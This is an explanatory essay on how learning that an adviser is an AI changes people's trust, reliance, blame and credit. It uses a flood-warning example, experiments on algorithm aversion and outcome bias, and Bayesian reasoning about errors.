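# How Knowing an Agent Is an AI Shifts Credit and Blame for Outcomes

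## What credit, blame and trust mean when the adviser is an AI

People often judge advice, decisions and mistakes differently once they learn that these came from an artificial intelligence (AI) system rather than a person. A difference caused by the label alone is a label effect. Some experiments on label effects find algorithm aversion, a preference for a human source over an algorithm that performs as well or better. Others find algorithm appreciation, where people give the same advice more weight because they think an algorithm produced it. The results are hard to compare, partly because the experiments may measure different things, such as how much people trust a system, whether they follow it or whom they blame.

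A single case helps to keep these apart. Suppose a forecaster watches the river above a small town. On a Tuesday evening the gauges and rainfall models together put the chance of a flood that night at 70 percent, and the forecaster issues a warning. About half the town leaves. In one version the river comes over its banks and fills the empty houses. In the other the rain stops short of the valley, and several hundred people have slept on the floor of a sports hall for nothing. Now run both versions twice, once with a meteorologist as the forecaster and once with an AI system, and keep the evidence, the wording and the hour the same. (The flood is a disaster for the town, but it is the good outcome for the warning, because it makes the warning right.)

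### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's belief or attitude that a source is competent and well-disposed. Researchers usually measure it with ratings. Reliance is the extent to which the person follows the source's advice, whether fully, partly or not at all. Trust and reliance can differ. A resident may tell a pollster that she does not trust flood-warning software but still evacuate when it advises her to, because she would rather spend a night in a sports hall than risk drowning. Her neighbour may rate the software highly but stay because his mother cannot travel.

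People's stated trust in an AI does not always match their behaviour. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which people report trusting an AI system and then do not use it. It also describes a cross-cultural study in which participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet revised their judgments about equally after advice from either. Evidence that an AI label changes people's ratings is therefore weak evidence that it changes their behaviour.

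Some philosophers object that nobody can trust an AI, because trust requires a trustee with good will or a sense of obligation. They think a person can only rely on an AI system, as she relies on a chair. Everett and colleagues answer that even if this is right, it doesn't settle how people actually treat these systems. Participants in one study found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". The review also separates performance trust, which concerns whether the system works, from moral trust, which concerns whether it is ethical and sincere. A false alarm damages the town's performance trust, while a rumour that an insurance company had tuned the software to suit itself would damage moral trust even if every forecast came true.

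Reliance has its own measures. For numerical advice, researchers use the weight on advice:

$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

A resident who expects the river to reach 4 metres, hears a forecast of 6 and settles on 5.5 has moved 1.5 of the 2 metres towards the forecast, which gives the advice a weight of 0.75. If she had expected 6 metres from the start, the gap would be zero and the weight would be undefined. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) makes the same point about yes-or-no decisions: we can't infer reliance when a person's first decision already matches the advice. When the two differ, the paper sorts the results into four kinds. Overreliance is giving up a right decision for wrong advice, and underreliance is keeping a wrong decision despite right advice. In the other two kinds, the person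 keeps a right decision against wrong advice or gives up a wrong decision for right advice.

This sorting works well when the advice has a clear right answer, as with a medical image that does or does not show a tumour, but less well for the flood. Under this scoring, a resident who leaves on a 70 percent warning and comes home to a dry house has followed wrong advice, even though leaving was sensible and she should do the same next time.

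### Causal responsibility, blame and credit

Causal responsibility is the extent to which an agent's action brought about an outcome. The forecaster caused the families' night in the sports hall but not the flood, and the warning had this effect only because people relied on it. The same reliance can lead to different outcomes. The families leave whether or not the flood comes, but the warning saves lives if it does and wastes their evening if it doesn't. Causal responsibility can also exist without reliance, as when an AI system shuts the floodgates by itself and affects the town without anybody taking its advice.

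Blame means holding an agent responsible for a bad outcome, and credit means holding an agent responsible for a good one. Causing the outcome is not enough for either. Nobody blames a falling branch that breaks a gauge and sets off a false alarm, but people can blame a meteorologist who causes the same alarm by skipping a routine check and misreading the gauge. Blame also differs from trust. People stop trusting an old barometer without resenting it, and they can resent a colleague for one careless evening while trusting her the next day.

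Credit and blame can also go to different parties. For example, a town could blame an AI system for a false alarm but credit the engineers who built it or the mayor who bought it for a correct warning. Researchers cannot detect this difference if they measure only blame.

### Liability

Liability is a legal duty to answer for damage, usually by paying compensation. The clearest case of liability without blame is the European Parliament and Council's directive on *liability for defective products* (2024), a European Union law that holds manufacturers liable for damage from defective products whether or not they were at fault. It counts software as a product and treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. A product is defective if it lacks the safety a person is entitled to expect. If a product's whole purpose is to prevent damage, courts must take into account any failure to prevent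 it.

If the AI system instead gives no warning and the river floods, the developer may owe residents for their ruined furniture, even if its engineers worked carefully and nobody in town thinks badly of them. The developer has a defence if the science of the time could not have revealed the defect. After a false alarm, the town may be furious, but purely economic loss, such as a day's missed wages, does not by itself trigger liability under the directive.

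The directive covers products, so it doesn't apply to a meteorologist's own judgment, and any claim against her would fall under other national rules. Replacing her with software therefore changes who must pay, even if residents blame the forecaster as much as before. How far the change goes is uncertain, because the directive does not count information as a product and a defence lawyer could argue that a flood forecast is information.

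EU member states have until 9 December 2026 to put Directive 2024/2853 into national law (EU Monitor, *Directive 2024/2853*). The European Commission also proposed separate liability rules for AI in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025. Members of the European Parliament were still arguing in October 2026 over whether to bring them back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

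### Outcome bias

On Tuesday evening the two versions of the flood case are identical. A resident who calls the warning wise after the flood and foolish after the dry night shows outcome bias, because she judges the decision by how it turned out rather than by what the forecaster could know at the time.

The classic experiments are in Baron and Hershey's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988). In the first, 20 students read 15 short medical cases and rated each decision from 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite decision inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a 55-year-old man has chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeds, and in another the man dies. Baron and Hershey told the students to rate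 the thinking behind the decision, and each student saw both versions, spaced far apart in the questionnaire.

Students rated the physician's decision 0.85 on average when the patient lived and −0.05 when the patient died. The gap averaged 0.70 across all seven matched pairs of cases. Students rated the successful version higher in 44 percent of comparisons and the failed version higher in 9 percent. In the rest they gave equal ratings, often because they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. When the experimenters asked the last eight students whether outcomes ought to count, seven said no, though all seven showed the bias.

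The students may have suspected that the physician knew something they did not, in which case a death would be fair evidence of a poor decision. Baron and Hershey accept that an outcome is a reasonable clue to information that the decision maker had and the judge lacks. So a later experiment used gambles on a fair roulette wheel, where participants knew everything the decision maker knew. On a scale from −30 to 30, they rated a man's choice of an 80 percent chance of $300 over a certain $200 at 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. They also gave lower ratings to people who had refused a gamble that would have won.

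Outcome bias differs from hindsight bias, in which knowing the result changes a person's estimate of how likely it was. After the dry night, a resident with hindsight bias insists that the chance of a flood was always well below 70 percent, while one with outcome bias can accept the 70 percent and still call the warning a bad decision.

Twenty students is a small sample, but the finding has held up. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version, so nobody could copy an earlier answer. The gap grew to 1.36 points for a physician's decision. *Consumer Evaluations of Decision Makers When Process Conflicts with Outcome*, a study closer to the flood case, asked people to judge a dam manager who held back excess water instead of releasing it. It varied the forecast odds of rain and,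 independently, whether heavy rain came, and also found strong evidence of outcome bias.

### Moral luck

Outcome bias concerns errors in judging decisions. Whether results may properly affect blame is an older question that philosophers have not settled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) describes a conflict between how we constantly judge people and the principle that we can morally assess them only to the extent that what we assess them for depends on factors under their control. For example, two drivers forget to have their brakes checked and both sets of brakes fail, but a child is in the path of only one car. Most people blame that driver more. Moral luck occurs when such a judgment is correct even though a significant part of what the person is judged for depends on factors outside their control.

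One proposed solution separates how much a person is responsible for from how blameworthy she is. The driver who hits the child is responsible for a death and the other driver is not, but they may be equally blameworthy. The law is also divided. The United States generally punishes murder more than attempted murder, while the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal law, prescribes the same punishment for attempted and completed crimes for at least some offences.

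The wording of the question therefore matters in experiments on AI. If people know everything the forecaster knew but rate the quality of its reasoning lower after a dry night, they have made a mistake. If they blame the forecaster more, they may have made a mistake or they may hold a defensible view about luck. Baron and Hershey avoided asking about responsibility because it can make sense to punish people more when the consequences are worse. With an AI forecaster, there is also the question of whether a machine can deserve blame. Philosophers who think people can only rely on a machine have much the same reason to deny that it can, but experiments can test whether people blame it anyway.

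### What the AI label could change

People judge other people by results, so it is no surprise if they judge AI systems that way too. The open question is whether the label strengthens, weakens or reverses the habit. Let $J$ be the average rating of the warning. There are two label effects to compare, one for each outcome:

$$L_{\text{good}} = J(\text{AI, flood}) - J(\text{person, flood})$$
$$L_{\text{bad}} = J(\text{AI, no flood}) - J(\text{person, no flood})$$

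If people simply like AI forecasters less, regardless of the outcome, both numbers are negative and equal. If the numbers differ, the label's effect depends on the outcome. When $L_{\text{bad}}$ is lower, people hold bad results against the AI more than against the person. When it is higher, the AI label reduces the effect of the result, and in an extreme case people would rate the AI better after a false alarm than after a correct warning.

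The same kind of asymmetry appears when both possible decision makers are human. In the bypass replication, Aiyer and colleagues varied whether the physician or the patient chose the operation. After a success, their ratings were nearly the same, at 1.81 for the physician and 1.76 for the patient. After a failure, the physician's rating was 0.45 and the patient's was 0.90. So who made the decision affects ratings even when no AI is involved, and it affects them more after a failure. Because every version of the experiment stated the outcome, it cannot show whether success raises ratings or failure lowers them. Studies of AI that compare only good and bad results have the same limitation.

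In the same data, one measure is a poor proxy for another. Participants thought the patient was more responsible for the decision than the physician, yet after a failure they judged the patient's decision more kindly than the physician's. They also assigned more responsibility after successes than after failures, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

A larger drop for the AI would not prove bias either. Residents who have known the meteorologist for twenty years learn little from one dry night, but if the software arrived last month, that night is a sizeable part of what they know about it, and they may reasonably revise their opinion of it more.

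### Users, bystanders and people affected

Studies of AI advice often compare answers from participants in different positions as if the position made no difference. The user receives the advice and has to act on it. In the flood case, this might be the mayor, who must decide whether to order an evacuation before anyone knows if the river will flood. The outcome can only affect how she responds to the next warning, and the forecaster's record is legitimate evidence for that decision. The bystander, perhaps a newspaper reader in another city, learns of the warning and the result together and has nothing at stake. Most experiments with written scenarios, including the bypass case, put participants in this position. The affected person is the resident whose house floods or who loses a night to an unnecessary evacuation, and who may have had no say in the decision.

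One person can hold two of these positions, as a resident does when she reads the warning and decides for herself whether to leave. This overlap seems to affect how people judge a decision. In the bypass replication, 45 participants who read about the physician deciding raised ethical concerns when explaining their ratings, compared with 3 who read about the patient deciding for himself. Part of what looks like a reaction to an AI decision maker could therefore be a reaction to anyone deciding on another person's behalf.

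The mayor is in the same position as a reviewer, who checks an AI system's output and may accept, change or override it. If reviewers react to the AI label or the last visible failure rather than the quality of the output, they will override good outputs and let bad ones through. European law will soon depend on such reviewers. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* includes human oversight among the AI Act's requirements, and *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives December 2027 and August 2028 as the dates when the rules for high-risk systems start to apply.

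## How to tell a reaction to the AI label from a reaction to performance

After an AI system makes a bad forecast, a reviewer may start overriding more of its forecasts. She may be holding the mistake against it because it is an AI, or she may have correctly learned that the system is worse than she thought. Her behaviour looks the same either way, so separating the two explanations requires an experiment with the right comparisons and a standard for how strongly a sensible person should react to one mistake.

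### The difference of differences

The label effects $L_{\text{good}}$ and $L_{\text{bad}}$ compare the AI with a person after a good and a bad outcome. The outcome-dependent asymmetry is the gap between them:

$$A = L_{\text{bad}} - L_{\text{good}}$$

Suppose people rate their trust in a forecaster from 0 to 100, and the averages come out like this (the numbers are invented):

| | After a success | After a failure |
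|---|---|---|
| AI | 80 | 50 |
| Person | 70 | 60 |
| AI minus person | +10 | −10 |

The asymmetry is −10 − 10 = −20. The AI's rating drops by 30 points and the person's by 10, which is the same 20-point difference.

A researcher who ran only the failure condition would report algorithm aversion, and one who ran only the success condition would report algorithm appreciation. Averaging over both outcomes would cancel the +10 and −10, so the label would seem to have no effect.

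Researchers should report all four average ratings because the asymmetry can mislead on its own. If the AI's ratings were 60 and 30, $A$ would still be −20, but people would prefer the person whatever the outcome. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, a meta-analysis of experiments on AI and human sources, uses four hypothetical averages to illustrate a similar problem. People can switch from preferring AI to preferring humans without any statistical interaction, and there can be an interaction even when they prefer humans in every condition.

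These comparisons also need many participants. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 20 and each condition has 100 people, the standard error is about 2.8 points for a single label effect and 4 points for the asymmetry between two label effects. Estimating the asymmetry as precisely as a single effect takes twice as many people per condition. A small study that finds no asymmetry may have missed one of 5 points.

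### Why ratings, reliance and choices disagree

Weight on advice can replace ratings in the same formula. People see a forecast, learn whether it came true, and then decide how far to move their own estimate towards the next forecast. The weight is the change in their estimate divided by the initial gap between that estimate and the advice. It usually lies between 0, for ignoring the advice, and 1, for adopting it. But a resident who expects the river to reach 4 metres and hears a forecast of 6 gets a weight of 1.5 if she changes her estimate to 7, and −0.5 if she changes it to 3. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, followed the usual practice of resetting values above 1 to 1 and values below 0 to 0. The measure is also unstable when the first estimate is close to the advice. If the forecast is 6 metres, a resident who moves from 5.9 to 6.1 gets a weight of 2.

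The right weight to give advice depends on its source. When the advice comes from one randomly chosen person, people generally do best by averaging it with their own estimate, which gives it a weight of 0.5. In one test, Logg and colleagues showed some participants an estimate from one person drawn from a pool of 314, and others an estimate that an algorithm had computed from all 314. Participants gave the person's estimate a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34. But they should have given the algorithm's estimate a weight of about 1, so although they relied on it more, they also underused it more, by 0.66 compared with 0.26 for the person's.

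People's choices between sources can change even when their ratings don't. In another experiment, 403 people picked whose estimate would decide their bonus in a task about airline passengers. The algorithm was chosen by 88 percent of those who could pick it or another participant, and by 66 percent of those who could pick it or themselves. Average confidence in the algorithm was almost the same in the two groups, at 3.80 and 3.72. A choice depends on the alternative, which a rating of the algorithm leaves out. But a choice doesn't show how much better someone thinks the AI is, because people who think it is slightly better and people who think it is far better will both pick it.

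Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) called AI systems weak at mathematics but used them anyway because no one else was available at two in the morning. They trusted human experts more but relied on them less. Interviews like these can explain why trust and reliance differ, but not how often they do.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experimental papers and argue that measuring trust doesn't show whether people follow an AI when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, treats accepting advice or delegating a task as a proxy for trust, but one that can be interpreted only by considering the incentives and information people had.

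### Designs that imitate a label effect

The most obvious mistake is to compare an AI with a person who performs differently. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool that drew diagrams and got one, three or five out of ten wrong. Participants then bid for the chance to use it and win 50 cents if it succeeded. Average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents. The experiment had no human-labelled condition, so the drop in bids shows a reaction to performance. The reaction was not excessive, since a person who cared only about average winnings and expected the demonstrated success rate to continue would have bid about 45 cents after one error and 25 after five, a larger drop. Participants had to write their own prompts, so they may have doubted themselves as well as the tool. If the experiment had compared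 an AI that made five errors with a person who made one, the same reaction could have been mistaken for algorithm aversion.

Researchers can separate the two reactions by keeping the advice identical and changing only the label, but labels such as "doctor" and "algorithm" also differ in the expertise they imply. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) cites research in which descriptions of the human and the algorithm changed how competent each seemed, and so produced aversion to the algorithm in some cases and appreciation of it in others. Logg and colleagues criticise comparisons between algorithms and medical experts for this reason, but their own airline experiment made the algorithm seem more expert than the person. They described the algorithm as a sophisticated model built by "thoughtful analysts" and the person as just another participant. Some of the 88 percent who chose the algorithm were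 probably choosing experts over an amateur.

Comparing the AI with the participant's own judgment can also make confidence in oneself look like a reaction to the AI label. In the airline experiment, people had more confidence in their own estimates than in a fellow participant's, with averages of 2.86 and 2.53. Someone who rejects an AI's advice in favour of her own opinion might have rejected a colleague's advice just as quickly. Reviewers nearly always have an opinion of their own, so a high override rate shows a label effect only if they override the same outputs less often when they believe a person produced them.

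The last mistake is to leave out the good outcome. A gap of −10 after a failure could arise as in the invented survey, where people rated the AI higher until it failed, or it could equally come from people who rate the AI 10 points lower whatever happens. To show that failure itself lowers people's opinion of an algorithm more than their opinion of a human, as Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey argued in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), researchers need to know how people judge both without the failure.

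### When unequal treatment is rational

Even a perfect experiment can show a large asymmetry among people with no prejudice. Suppose that, before seeing any forecasts, a town thinks its AI forecaster has a 90 percent chance of being sound, with an error rate of 2 percent, and a 10 percent chance of being broken, with an error rate of 50 percent. The town thinks its human forecaster has a 90 percent chance of being good, with an error rate of 15 percent, and a 10 percent chance of being weak, with an error rate of 25 percent.

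Imagine 1,000 such AI systems, each making one forecast. The 900 sound ones make 18 errors and the 100 broken ones make 50, so the expected error rate is 68 in 1,000, or 6.8 percent. Now the town sees an error. Of the 68 errors, 50 came from broken systems, so the chance that this system is broken has gone from 10 percent to about 74 percent. Its expected error rate on the next forecast is

$$0.26 \times 2\% + 0.74 \times 50\% \approx 37\%$$

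In the same calculation for 1,000 people, the 900 good forecasters make 135 errors and the 100 weak ones make 25, so the expected error rate is 16 percent. Because good forecasters also make many mistakes, an error raises the chance that a forecaster is weak from 10 percent to only about 16 percent. The forecaster's expected error rate then rises only from 16 percent to about 16.6 percent.

| Expected error rate | At the start | After a correct forecast | After an error |
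|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 6.8% | 4.6% | 37.3% |
| Person | 16.0% | 15.9% | 16.6% |

The AI's expected accuracy is about 11 points higher than the person's after a correct forecast and about 21 points lower after an error. The asymmetry $A$ is −32, larger than in the invented survey, and it comes entirely from applying Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence. $A$ shows bias only if it is more negative than the evidence warrants.

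This argument concerns only what to expect from the next forecast, so it can justify lower trust and less reliance, but not outcome bias in judging the last one. An unlucky result is also weaker evidence of a broken system than a plain error is. When a sound system gives a 70 percent chance of flooding, the night will be dry three times in ten. If a broken system's warnings are worthless and the river floods one night in ten, the night will be dry after nine in ten of its warnings. A dry night is then only three times as likely with a broken system, and it raises the chance that the system is broken from 10 percent to 25 percent, not to 74 percent.

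*Explaining Algorithm Aversion with Metacognitive Bandits* (Kumar, Patel and colleagues, 2021) models a person who repeatedly decides whether to ask an AI for help. The simulated person starts with almost no opinion about the AI and no bias against it. In one run, the AI's first answer is wrong and the simulated person never asks again. People in this setting learn how accurate the AI is only when they consult it, so someone who stops asking can't correct a mistaken impression of it. In the accompanying experiment, 40 students judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. They were right 69 percent of the time on their own and the AI was right 81 percent of the time, but some students stopped asking it after a few trials. People can therefore respond reasonably to early evidence and still stop using an adviser that is more accurate than they are.

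### How much depends on the starting assumptions

The Bayesian case depends mostly on the town's assumptions. If the town starts out 99 percent sure that the AI is sound, one error raises the expected error rate from 2.5 percent to about 12 percent. If instead a broken system errs only 5 percent of the time, the rate rises from 2.3 percent to 2.7 percent, which leaves little reason to treat the AI differently.

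Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) argue in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* that when people don't know how a source generates its advice, no single Bayesian answer is correct without further assumptions. The researchers asked 377 participants to judge whether people in photographs were over 21, before and after seeing an AI recommendation. Participants changed their judgments most when the recommendation contradicted a belief they were nearly certain of. The Bayesian-style model the researchers tested predicts relatively small changes in such cases, so it described participants poorly. Before calling a reaction irrational, an experimenter should at least ask participants what error rates they expect, or tell them the actual rates.

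Classifying an AI as either sound or broken may also be a mistake, because it treats a failure on one task as evidence about every other task. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, gave 414 school mathematics problems to ChatGPT 3.5, now several generations old. It got 82 percent right, against 67 percent for the average person, and its errors were unrelated to how hard people found a problem. Participants asked to predict its performance still lowered their expectations more after it failed an easy problem than after a hard one.

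This kind of inference can also lead people to rely too much on an AI. In a follow-up experiment, participants repeatedly assigned problems to an AI or to a person. People did better on the easy set (78 percent against the AI's 66), and the AI did better on the hard set (66 percent against 23). The best policy was to give the easy set to the person and the hard set to the AI, but 34 percent of participants gave both sets to the AI when it had a name and a human-like manner, compared with 15 percent when the experimenters presented it as a black box. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) similarly reports that people expect an AI's different abilities to rise and fall together, even after seeing evidence that they don't.

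### What a track record changes

The town's reaction to an error should shrink as the AI's record grows. In the Bayesian case, a correct forecast is 1.96 times as likely from a sound AI (98 percent) as from a broken one (50 percent), while an error is 25 times as likely from a broken one. The odds start at 9 to 1 in favour of sound. After $k$ correct forecasts and then one error, they are

$$\frac{P(\text{sound})}{P(\text{broken})} = \frac{9 \times 1.96^{k}}{25}$$

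If the AI has no record, the odds that it works are 0.36 to 1 after the error, which matches the earlier 74 percent chance that it is broken. If it has made five correct forecasts, the error raises its expected error rate from 2.2 percent to 6.2 percent. After ten correct forecasts, the rate rises only from 2.0 percent to 2.2 percent. A broken system has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting ten forecasts right in a row, so the town already knows that this one works and can attribute the error to a working system's 2 percent error rate. For a human forecaster with the same record, the expected error rate rises from 15.3 percent to 15.5 percent. Because the two increases are about equally small, they no longer justify punishing the AI more than the human.

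The record has to be for the same task and the same version of the system, because a software update or an unfamiliar river brings back some of the doubt. Researchers can test the effect of the label by showing participants identical long records for an AI and a person, each followed by the same error. If trust in the AI still falls much further than trust in the person, ignorance about the AI's quality is no longer a good explanation, although participants may suspect that the software has just changed.

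### Copies of the same system

When a hundred towns use the same forecasting software, an error in one town is evidence about the software in all of them, whereas one meteorologist's misreading of a gauge is little evidence about the meteorologist in the next town. It can therefore be sensible for people in more towns to react to the AI's mistake. Correct forecasts are also evidence about every copy, so ten in ten towns can count in the software's favor as much as ten in one town. They count for less if the same storm covered all ten towns, because the copies were then solving nearly the same problem.

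Shared faults also change how errors cluster. Suppose each of the hundred towns gets a wrong forecast on 2 percent of nights. With independent forecasters, about two towns get a wrong forecast on a given night, and all hundred almost never do. With copies that always fail together, the average is still two, but on 2 percent of nights every town gets a wrong forecast. Asking a second copy to check the first would not help, because it would make the same error.

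Switching to another company's model may help less than it seems. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared over 350 models and found that, on one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with a third if they had picked at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models from different companies, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. That comparison probably overstates the difference, because Spiro computed each error by subtracting the outcome from the forecast. Two forecasters who said 50 percent to every question would therefore have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular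 flaw.

People also tend to get the same questions wrong. In data analysed in *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), three people labelling the same image were all wrong 39 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. The figure was 2.7 times for people judging emotions in video clips and for forecasters. Some questions are hard for everyone, and *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that how alike models seem depends on how a researcher defines independence and which models and questions the researcher compares.

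If forecast errors tend to hit many towns at once, a regional flood agency has good reason to pay for a second forecasting method that works differently. But a mayor has no reason to rely less on tonight's forecast for her own town, because its chance of being wrong is 2 percent whether or not ninety-nine other towns would share the error.

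## Loss of trust after people see an AI make a mistake

A town that drops its AI forecaster after one error may be reacting sensibly to the little evidence it has. Dietvorst and colleagues, whose experiments gave algorithm aversion its name, studied people who had more evidence. Many of them saw a statistical model outperform a human forecaster on the same predictions, but still bet their bonus on the human.

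### Five experiments with paid forecasts

In the first experiment, 361 people played admissions officers at a business school. They read real applications, which included details such as test scores, work experience and interview quality, and predicted each student's eventual percentile, meaning the percentage of the class that the student had outperformed. The researchers had built a statistical model from the same kind of data, and it also predicted each student's percentile.

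Participants began with an unpaid practice stage, which differed between four random groups:

- The control group skipped it.
- The human group made 15 forecasts and saw the true result after each one.
- The model group saw 15 of the model's forecasts and the true results.
- The model-and-human group made 15 forecasts and saw the model's forecasts and the true results too.

Participants then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for ten new students. Each forecast within 5 percentiles of the student's actual percentile earned them $1. People who had seen the model's results chose the model less often than people who had not. Seeing their own results did not make participants significantly less likely to choose their own forecasts.

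In the second experiment, all 206 participants saw both sets of forecasts, and the payment rule varied. The third and fourth were run online, with 410 and 1,036 people, and used US states instead of students. Participants ranked the states by their number of departing airline passengers. In the fifth, each of 354 people was matched with one participant from the first experiment. Each person saw exactly what their match had seen, then chose between the match's forecasts and the model's.

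The model forecast more accurately than the humans in all five experiments. The humans' average error was 15 to 29 percent larger than the model's in forecasts about students, and 90 to 97 percent larger in forecasts about airline passengers. Of the 741 people who saw both forecasters, 610 saw the model make smaller errors on average. But in three of the four experiments that allowed the comparison, people who had seen the model outperform the human were less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it perform. In the fourth, the smaller airline experiment, the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.11).

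### What participants learned from the errors

Participants also rated their confidence in each forecaster from 1 to 5. They did this only once, after choosing, so the effect of seeing the results can only be measured by comparing people who had seen them with people who had not. Each figure below averages either the two groups that had seen that forecaster's results or the two that had not.

| Experiment | Model, unseen | Model, seen | Person, unseen | Person, seen |
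|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, model or self | 3.11 | 2.56 | 2.65 | 2.57 |
| Airlines, model or self (410 people) | 3.49 | 3.32 | 2.96 | 2.97 |
| Airlines, model or self (1,036 people) | 3.68 | 3.35 | 2.88 | 2.84 |
| Students, model or another person | 3.29 | 2.87 | 3.06 | 2.88 |

Confidence in the model was significantly lower in every experiment among people who had seen its results. Confidence in the human was significantly lower only in the last experiment, where the human was someone other than the participant. In that experiment, confidence was 0.42 points lower for the model and 0.18 points lower for the person, compared with 0.55 and 0.08 when participants were judging themselves. The asymmetry therefore looks smaller when the alternative is another person, though these figures come from two separate experiments.

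People were also right to lose some confidence in the model. In the first experiment, the control group expected its forecasts to be within 5 percentiles of the truth 47 percent of the time. People who had seen only the model's results expected 28 percent, and the true rate was about 18 percent. On average, the model missed by about 23 points and the participants by about 27. If the students' percentiles were evenly spread, guessing "50" every time would miss by an average of 25 points. By that measure, the model was only slightly more accurate than a constant guess, and the participants' mistake was to abandon it for less accurate human forecasts.

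Seeing their own results also lowered people's expectations of themselves. The control group expected 37 percent of their own forecasts to hit the target, while people who had seen only their own results expected 27 percent. The actual figure was 14 percent. People who had seen both their own results and the model's still expected the model to do slightly better, with 37 percent of its forecasts hitting the target compared with 32 percent of their own, but they tended to bet on themselves.

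Confidence therefore explains only part of the choice. Across the experiments, most people who gave both forecasters the same confidence rating chose the human, especially if they had seen the model perform. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) distinguishes two possible sources of aversion, a belief that algorithms are less able and a dislike of choosing them whatever their ability. People who rated the forecasters equally and still chose the human seem to have the dislike, but some may have thought the human better by less than one point on the five-point scale. In Antoniou's experiment, people evaluated answers to economic questions with varying information about whether the source was human, and they showed no general preference for human answers.

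### The comparison these experiments leave out

Four of the five experiments compared the model with the participants themselves, so their results mix a reaction to the algorithm with a preference for one's own judgement. The fifth experiment avoids this problem and is therefore the most useful for label effects. Its result was in the same direction as the others.

Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human "after seeing them make the same mistake". But the algorithm and the humans made different mistakes, and the humans' were larger. If people react to the size of an error, the finding is more striking, because they lost less confidence in the worse forecaster. The finding is harder to interpret if people react to how much an error differs from what they expected, since they may not be surprised by a large error from a student volunteer.

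The control group also saw no forecasts, rather than a run of good ones. The experiments therefore show the effect of seeing a mixed record, and can't separate the trust lost because of the algorithm's misses from any trust its hits restored. The algorithm was a statistical formula, so these experiments don't show whether people react the same way to a system that talks to them. Later experiments address that question.

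### Do people expect machines to be perfect?

The best-known explanation is the perfect automation schema, the belief that machines don't make mistakes. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* (Han and Ko, 2025) uses it to explain why one visible error could damage trust so much. In this account, people expect hardly any errors from a machine and some from a person, so a machine's error disappoints them more. They blame a person's error on circumstances but take a machine's error as a sign that it is fundamentally inadequate, so they stop relying on the machine sooner.

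The larger airline experiment gives some evidence of what people expect at the start. Control participants expected the model to get the exact rank of 30.4 of the 50 states, or 61 percent, which is far from perfect but well above the 6 or so it got. They also expected 16.7 exact ranks from themselves and would have got about 2.2, so they overestimated the model about fivefold and themselves more than sevenfold. Other research is divided. *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which people expected more from machines, one in which they overestimated the human instead, and one that found no difference in initial trust.

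It is unclear whether people were more disappointed by the model than by themselves. Participants who had seen only the model's results expected it to get 15.2 ranks exactly right, half the control group's figure. Those who had seen only their own results expected to get 8.4 right, also half the control group's figure. Expectations fell by more ranks for the model but by the same proportion, and the theory doesn't specify which should matter. In the smaller airline experiment, participants rated the model's performance against their expectations, from 1 (much worse) to 5 (much better). The two groups that had seen it perform gave averages of 2.99 and 3.11, which is about what they had expected. These ratings give little evidence of disappointment, though participants may have adjusted their memory of what they expected, and this was also the experiment with the weakest aversion.

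There is less evidence that people see a machine's errors as a fundamental defect. Seeing the model's results modestly raised the perceived likelihood of a "really bad" estimate, from about 3.8 to 4.4 on a nine-point scale, and the researchers did not ask the same question about the human forecaster. People can also be averse to the model without believing that the human is more likely to be perfect. Among people who thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast, 55 percent bet on it if they had seen it perform, compared with 63 percent if they had not.

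A rival explanation is that people think a machine will repeat its errors while a person will learn from them. On a scale where 3 meant the two were equal and 5 meant the human was much better, participants rated humans at 3.7 to 3.9 for learning from mistakes, and gave similar ratings for getting better with practice. If people did improve this way, their past errors would be weaker evidence about their later forecasts. But participants in the second experiment barely improved. They missed by 29.1 percentiles on average during the 15 practice rounds with feedback, and by 28.6 in the paid rounds that followed.

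If people distrust machines because machines repeat their mistakes, correcting a mistake should restore more trust in a machine than in a person, since the machine's fault should stay fixed. *To Err is Human, To Correct is Algorithmic* (Sun and Cryder, 2020) reports this pattern. After an algorithm and a human judge made similar errors and corrected them, people kept trusting the algorithm but lost confidence in the human. A second study, in which 761 people read scenarios from six domains and chose between an algorithm and a human, gave consistent results. The perfect automation schema could perhaps also explain this if people assume that a corrected machine is perfect again, but the permanence explanation predicts it directly.

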